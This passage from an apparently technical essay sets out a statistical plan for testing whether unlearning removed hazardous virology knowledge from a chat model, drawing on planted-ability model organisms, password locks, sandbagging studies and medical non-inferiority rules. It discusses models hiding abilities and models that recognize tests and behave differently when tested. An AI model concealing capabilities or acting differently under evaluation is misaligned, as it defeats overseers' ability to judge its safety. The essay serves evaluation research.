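The first row might suit a model trained on carefully filtered data. The second is more realistic for an unlearned model, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge learned in pretraining after every unlearning method they tried. A clean result in the second row is too weak to support a claim of removal, because it still leaves a 30 percent chance that the ability remains, or more than 50 percent if the test's sensitivity is at the low end of the interval.

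Testing more models with planted abilities would narrow the interval, but slowly. If a test flagged all 20, the lower limit on its detection rate would be 83 percent. It would need to flag 72 out of 72 to raise that limit to 95 percent. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few models to estimate detection rates. Even if a test had exposed both hidden abilities in their main game, the lower limit would have been 16 percent.

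Sensitivity also depends on the size of the hidden ability. Each test has a detection limit, the smallest ability it finds reliably. Suppose the 20 planted models could score 20 points above guessing on the hazardous questions, and the test flags only 9 of another 20 models whose hidden ability is worth 5 points. A clean result is then reasonable evidence against a 20-point residual ability but weak evidence against a 5-point one. If the developer has declared a margin of 5 points, the planted abilities should be about that size.

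Tests can also miss an ability because it appears only on rare prompts. If it appears on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 300 independent prompts will miss it 74 percent of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any cap on the number of independent trials, there is a rate of harmful outputs below which finding none is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are.

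### Whether planted abilities resemble leftover ones

The main objection is that a sensitivity of 90 percent, measured on models with planted abilities, may not apply to the developer's unlearned model, because planted abilities may be easier to find. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock can be one simple rule, while real abilities may be hidden for more complicated reasons. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. A password-locked model also has at least one prompt that brings out the whole ability, whereas an unlearned model may have none, even if retraining would restore the knowledge.

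Planted abilities may also be harder to find than hidden abilities that arise by accident, because the team that built the models for Taylor and colleagues was trying to defeat the testers. Taylor and colleagues list shallow unlearning as one way a model could end up with a hidden ability by accident.

The best evidence that the planting method matters comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, in two small models. Within each quirk, they matched how often the models showed it. A tool that describes a model's activations in words led to the right quirk in 41.1 percent of cases, and in 16.3 percent for models that had picked up the quirk from the answers of another model that had it. In *AuditBench*, average success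 ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 percent depending on the planting method.

The usual response is to plant the ability by several methods, as both of these studies recommend. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 models, made from three base models by four methods. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated their training for one quirk with the data in a different order, detection barely changed, so a tester learns little more from 20 runs of one method than from a few. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends that the planted models also keep their general abilities, because a damaged model does not represent a capable one well.

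The tester should then report each route separately. Suppose the 18 successes out of 20 were five out of five on each of three routes and three out of five on the fourth. Sensitivity on the fourth route, the worst, is then 60 percent, with an interval from 15 to 95 percent. A developer who doesn't know which route most resembles unlearning should rely on the result for the fourth route, or build more models for it.

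Hiding the ability by several methods makes it less likely that a test works only on one artificial kind of model, but it doesn't fully answer the objection if none of those methods is unlearning. A closer positive control is an unlearned model that has already failed another test, such as the RMU model that relearned biology seven times as fast as a filtered model. If a new test finds no hidden ability in that model, finding none in other RMU models shouldn't be taken as evidence that they have lost the ability.

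Traits that nobody planted can serve the same purpose as planted ones. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behavior. A model that already has the behavior tends to pick it up in training more readily than one without it. This method worked on five models with planted behaviors, where ten prompting techniques had failed.

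The method also worked on Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. Training 5 percent of the adjustable weights produced 64 percent as much of this behavior as training all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in Qwen3.6, the figure was zero. These results are encouraging, but they concern behaviors rather than knowledge, and the difference disappears if the tester trains too many weights or too few. Natural cases are limited too, because researchers can use only those that somebody has already found, which may be the easy ones.

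Models increasingly recognize tests, which weakens the constancy assumption that a model behaves in use as it did in the test. Adding more tests may not help much, because a model that uses the same strategy whenever it infers it is being tested can distort all the results in the same way.

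## A test plan for one unlearned model

Suppose a developer has unlearned hazardous virology from a chat model and wants to claim that the knowledge is gone and that ten other abilities are intact. The ten are textbook virology, immunology, molecular biology, medicine, chemistry, general knowledge, harmless questions that mention a virus, mathematics, programming and answering in Spanish. The plan below, including its scores and churn rates, is invented. The developer would publish the plan, with a date, before running the edited model on any test questions.

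### The plan

The developer estimates eleven quantities. For each retained ability, the developer estimates the original model's accuracy minus the edited model's, over every question in the test, on the first attempt and within 4,096 tokens. For hazardous virology, the developer estimates the edited model's accuracy minus that of a reference model never trained on the subject, after giving both models the same further training. The developer splits the hazardous facts into five parts, trains both models on four parts and tests them on the fifth. The developer does this five times, starting each model from the same weights and holding out a different part each time, so that every fact is tested and neither model is tested on facts from its further training.

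The developer runs four models with the same settings and scoring program: the original, the edited model, the never-trained reference and a smaller model from the same family. The reference is by far the most expensive. A developer who can't afford it can still test the ten retained abilities, but should claim only that the edited model scores lower on hazardous questions.

The margins for retained abilities are based on the developer's smaller, cheaper model. It scores 4 points below the original in medicine, chemistry, general knowledge and the questions that mention a virus. It scores 6 points below in mathematics, programming and Spanish, and 10 below in the three biology subjects. Each margin is half the gap, because customers who pay for the larger model should get something closer to it than to the cheaper one. For hazardous virology, the margin is 5 points in either direction. A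 model that anyone can download already beats the reference by that much, so leftover knowledge of that size would add little to what is available.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends using this kind of reason to choose a margin, rather than picking a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, preregistered a margin of 2 points and kept it for all later accuracy comparisons, which is good practice. But it describes 2 points as the smallest margin its paired comparisons can show, which is unrelated to how much accuracy users can lose without harm. Singh lets a developer who can't get enough questions widen the margin and report the wider one. EMA would call that margin arbitrary, because it is chosen for being achievable. Singh's other option, reporting the interval without certifying anything, is safer.

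The number of questions follows from the sample-size formula with 95 percent intervals, using churn from a small pilot.

| Test | Margin | Expected churn | Expected loss | Questions per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook virology, immunology, molecular biology | 5 points | 25% | 1 point | 2,467 |
| Medicine, chemistry, general knowledge, questions that mention a virus | 2 points | 14% | 0 | 5,525 |
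| Mathematics, programming, Spanish | 3 points | 18% | 0 | 3,157 |
| Hazardous virology, edited against never-trained | 5 points either way | 40% | 0 | 2,080 |

A model that matches these expectations has an 80 percent chance of passing all ten retained tests and a 90 percent chance of passing the removal test, so it has a 72 percent chance of passing everything. The hazardous questions alone would cost about $100,000 at WMDP's cost per question.

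Each test also has controls. A rerun of the original model must pass all ten retained tests, and the smaller model must pass none of them. On the hazardous questions, the lower end of the interval for the original's lead over the reference must be at least 15 points. At most 1 of 20 models with 5 points of planted virology knowledge may pass the removal test. If a control fails, the developer discards that test's result, even if it was favorable.

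Every question is included in the score, except that a reviewer who has seen neither model's answers may remove a question whose answer key is wrong. EMA similarly accepts leaving out patients whom a trial enrolled by mistake. On the retained tests, an unreadable, unfinished or refused answer counts as wrong. Under that rule, a model that knew the answers to the hazardous questions but refused to give them would appear to have forgotten them. For those questions, the program instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four options, so a refusal can't affect the score.

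The model passes a test if the 95 percent interval lies inside the margin and fails if the wider 99.5 percent interval lies entirely beyond it. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Example | Measured loss | 95% interval | 99.5% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, margin 2 | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 | −1.0 to 1.8 | Pass |
| Immunology, margin 5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 5.6 | 0.8 to 6.4 | Inconclusive |
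| Textbook virology, margin 5 | 9.0 | 7.0 to 11.0 | 6.2 to 11.8 | Fail |

The whole claim passes if all eleven tests pass, fails if any test fails, and is otherwise inconclusive. Without the inconclusive verdict, the developer would have to report immunology as damaged, as Scharrenberg and Sun did with most of their copyright results.

After an inconclusive result, the developer can report the smallest margin the data support, as Ferrara does, but can't keep adding questions until the model passes. A model whose ability has dropped by exactly the margin has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one test and a 12 percent chance of passing at least one of five new tests. EMA warns that changing the sample size partway through can raise the error rate substantially, even when the people changing it don't know which group is which. The developer therefore needs a new plan for any later test and must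 report this result alongside the new one.

### Eleven tests and one claim

A claim that requires every test to succeed doesn't need stricter intervals, although running many tests usually calls for them because one may succeed by luck. Suppose the edited model has really lost 2 points in chemistry, so the claim is false. The model would still have to pass the chemistry test, which happens at most 2.5 percent of the time, and the other ten tests as well. Adding tests therefore can't make a false pass more likely. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* notes that it extends to non-inferiority.

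Requiring a model to pass every test can fail undamaged models. Regulators similarly require drugs for diseases such as migraine and Alzheimer's to succeed on several measures at once. According to *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, two independent tests that each have 80 percent power both succeed only 64 percent of the time. With ten such tests, an undamaged model would pass them all only 11 percent of the time.

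For an 80 percent chance of passing all ten, each test needs a power of 0.8 to the power of 1/10, or 97.8 percent. In the sample-size formula, that replaces 0.8416 with 2.0128. With 90 percent intervals, the number of questions grows by a factor of

((1.6449 + 2.0128) / (1.6449 + 0.8416))² = 2.16

With the 95 percent intervals used here, the factor is 2.01.

| Tests that must all pass | Chance that all pass at 80% power each | Power each test needs for 80% overall | Questions per test, 90% interval | Questions per test, 95% interval |
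|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 64% | 89.4% | 1.36 times | 1.31 times |
| 5 | 33% | 95.6% | 1.82 times | 1.72 times |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% | 2.16 times | 2.01 times |
| 20 | 1% | 98.9% | 2.50 times | 2.30 times |

The plan's ten retained tests therefore use about 39,000 questions instead of 19,400. Testing twenty abilities instead of ten would make each test only about 14 percent longer, but would double the number of tests.

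The assumption of independence is more realistic here than in medicine. In a drug trial, the same patients supply every measurement, so the errors tend to be correlated and the loss of power is smaller. A developer tests chemistry and programming with different questions, so the chance errors in the two scores are almost unrelated.

The ten tests don't need equal power. The seven subjects outside biology have large public benchmarks, so adding questions to their tests takes only computing time. If the developer raises the power of those seven tests to 99.5 percent by running about 30 percent more questions, the three biology tests need only 94 percent each. Each biology test then needs 1,924 questions instead of 2,467, which leaves about 1,600 fewer questions to write across the three.

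Running even more would be wise. If the model has really lost half a point on each of the seven, its chance of passing all ten tests with the planned numbers falls from 80 to 36 percent. Zephyr lost about that much on distant subjects after RMU, so assuming no loss is optimistic.

The intersection-union argument applies only to the joint claim about all ten abilities. If chemistry is inconclusive and the developer announces the nine abilities that passed, the developer is making separate claims chosen after seeing the results. Those claims require 99.5 percent intervals for all ten abilities.

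*PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, made this kind of correction. It tested five comparisons between two variants of its method, so it used 98 percent intervals instead of the 90 percent intervals that a single equivalence test needs. All five intervals lay within its margin of 7 points either side of zero. If the study had claimed only the joint result, that all five comparisons were equivalent, 90 percent intervals would have been enough. The margin is a bigger weakness than the intervals, because a reviewer suggested it after the main results were known. *PRISM* acknowledges this and calls the analysis exploratory.

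Declaring a failure also requires the correction, because one failed test is enough to reject the whole claim. With ordinary 95 percent intervals, a model that had lost exactly the margin on all ten abilities would have a 22 percent chance of appearing to have lost more than the margin on at least one. The plan therefore uses the 99.5 percent interval to decide whether an ability is damaged.

### Small losses that add up

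Developers usually edit a model more than once. Suppose this developer removes four more subjects, and each of the five edits lowers the model's general knowledge score by 1.5 points. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, on a test large enough to show that the loss is below 2 points, every edit passes. But after all five edits, the score has fallen 7.5 points, from 80 to 72.5 percent.

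*Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes a drug B that is non-inferior to drug A and a drug C that is non-inferior to B. If the margins are too wide, C may be worse than a placebo even though it passed its trial. Clinicians call this biocreep.

At 14 percent churn, an edit that really loses 1.5 points passes only about 35 percent of the time on MMLU's 14,042 questions. It would take about 44,000 questions for such an edit to pass 80 percent of the time. But a developer who makes several versions of each edit and releases one that passes could still let a model drift this way.

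Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software. A manufacturer proposed 200 successive updates, each slightly worse on one of two accuracy measures and better by half as much on the other. The policy accepted an update if it improved one measure and worsened the other by less than 5 points. When the policy compared each update with the latest approved version, sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) fell from 0.788 to 0.715. When it compared every update with the first version, sensitivity ended at 0.779.

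The basic remedy is therefore to compare each edited model with the first model. In the example above, the developer would then stop at the second edit, when the total loss reaches 3 points. All five edits would also have to share a single 2-point allowance, an average of 0.4 points each.

This remedy doesn't protect improvements made after the first version. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the updates got better for a while and then alternately worse and better. Comparing each update only with the first version let the software fall back from its improved level, and sensitivity ended at 0.749. It ended at 0.799 under a policy that compared each update with every approved version. A developer who also keeps training the model should therefore compare it with every approved version. The extra comparisons don't require stricter intervals, because the edited model must pass all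 of them, but they do make it harder for a good model to pass.

Drug researchers seldom have the first comparator in the same trial, so they have to reconstruct the comparison with it. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the original drug. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the problem by testing every length of treatment in one trial. A developer can easily do the same by storing the original weights and running all six models on the same questions.

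Some drift is likely even when each test works correctly. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated which treatments would pass under the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials. If 69 percent of new treatments are somewhat worse than the old ones, a treatment that passes has a median 56 percent chance of being worse, because the tests only rule out losses larger than the margin. The result depends on the assumed 69 percent, but the corresponding figure for unlearning is probably higher, because few edits that remove knowledge improve anything else.

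### Where the comparison with medicine is weakest

Benchmark questions are not a random sample of what people ask. A confidence interval accounts for the chance variation from using these chemistry questions instead of similar exam questions, but not for the difference between exam questions and a parent's rambling message about a child's rash. If an edit lowers scores by 1 point on exam questions and 6 points in long conversations, and users do equal amounts of both, their average loss is 3.5 points, while the measured loss is 1 point.

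The test questions may not resemble the prompts users send. The developer can reduce this difference by drawing some of the test from real prompts, with the users' permission, and weighting each type of prompt by how common it is. Real prompts often have no answer key, so people would have to grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

Developers also tend to choose among checkpoints (versions of an edited model) using the same tests they later report. Suppose ten checkpoints have all lost exactly 2 points in chemistry. If their measurement errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear about 0.8 points better than it is, and at least one will pass 22 percent of the time. Checkpoints tested on the same questions share much of their measurement error, so the true effect is smaller, but it always favors the developer.

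Drug companies face the same temptation when they choose a dose, and deal with it by testing the chosen dose on new patients. In its guidance on AI-based medical devices, the FDA distinguishes tuning data, which a manufacturer uses to choose among trained models, from test data. It wants the test data to be independent and generally to come from different sites. For a language model, a different team of question writers might serve the same purpose as a different site. The plan should name the checkpoint before anyone opens the final questions.

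A harder problem is that nobody can list all of a model's abilities. If an edit damages one ability in twenty and the developer tests ten at random, there is a 60 percent chance of missing all the damage. Drug trials miss side effects for a similar reason. Prescrire (2024), a French drug journal, points out that adverse effects can be rare or appear long after treatment ends, and that doctors need to keep monitoring drugs in use.

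The developer can do the same by collecting users' complaints after release and rerunning both models on the prompts involved. The developer can also look for the tokens whose loss rose most, which may point to abilities nobody thought to test. But the developer should name the ten abilities in the published claim and not write that "everything else" is intact, because passing on those ten is weak evidence about any other ability.

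Unlike a patient in a clinical trial, a model can in effect be given both treatments, because the developer can test the original and unlearned versions on the same questions. By Singh's figures, pairing the answers cuts the number of questions needed by a factor of between 2.3 (on GSM8K) and 14.7 (on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark).

### Whether the method rewards careless work

The medical statisticians Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a trial that botches its random assignment, so that half the patients in each group take the new drug and half take the old one. The two groups then do equally well, so the new drug passes even if it is worse.

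Smaller errors can also make a false pass more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 percent of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. If a software fault in the plan above sent a tenth of the edited model's questions to the original model, a true loss of 2 points would appear as 1.8, and the risk of a false pass in the 2-point tests would rise to about 6 percent.

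The complaint applies only to errors that make the two models look alike. It doesn't apply to asking too few questions, which makes the test harder to pass. Schumi and Wittes answer that investigators should design and monitor their trials better and keep every patient in the main analysis. A developer can go further, because many of these errors can be detected. If the scoring program can't read the answers, the smaller model will probably pass a test it was supposed to fail. If somebody loads the original weights twice by mistake, the churn will be close to that of a rerun. A fault that affects only a tenth of the questions could easily escape these checks, so the developer should also record which model produced each answer.

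Prescrire objects more fundamentally to non-inferiority trials. It told the EMA that new drugs should have to prove superior to the standard treatment in at least two trials, and that non-inferiority trials should be a rare exception for drugs with solid evidence of being less toxic or more convenient. Otherwise, patients may get a slightly worse drug with no benefit in return.

It would be unreasonable to require an unlearned model to be better at chemistry than the original, since the edit was meant to remove hazardous knowledge. But Prescrire's condition for exceptions still applies. Removing that knowledge is the benefit that might justify a small loss of ability, so the developer should run the removal test first. If the knowledge is still there, users would be accepting even a small loss without any benefit.

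### What regulators ask for

The closest existing rules concern medical software. FDA guidance from December 2024 describes a plan that the manufacturer of an AI-based device can submit before changing it. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests for each one and acceptance criteria fixed in advance. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change that departs from the plan, for instance because the software missed a performance criterion, would probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one could be illegal. The FDA lists a later final version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

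An acceptance criterion could be a non-inferiority margin, such as a loss of at most 2 points in sensitivity, or a minimum score. A minimum score protects less, because if the minimum is 75 percent and the original model scores 85, a loss of 9 points would still be acceptable.

US law also has a version of the remedy for biocreep. Some manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under an authorized plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before those changes.

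These rules cover software that counts as a medical device, so they don't apply to a general chat model from which a developer has removed virology knowledge. They also aren't evidence that any AI law, technical standard or laboratory safety framework requires a declared margin for such a model. A developer can declare one voluntarily, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* did, and at least one peer reviewer has asked for one, when reviewing *PRISM*.
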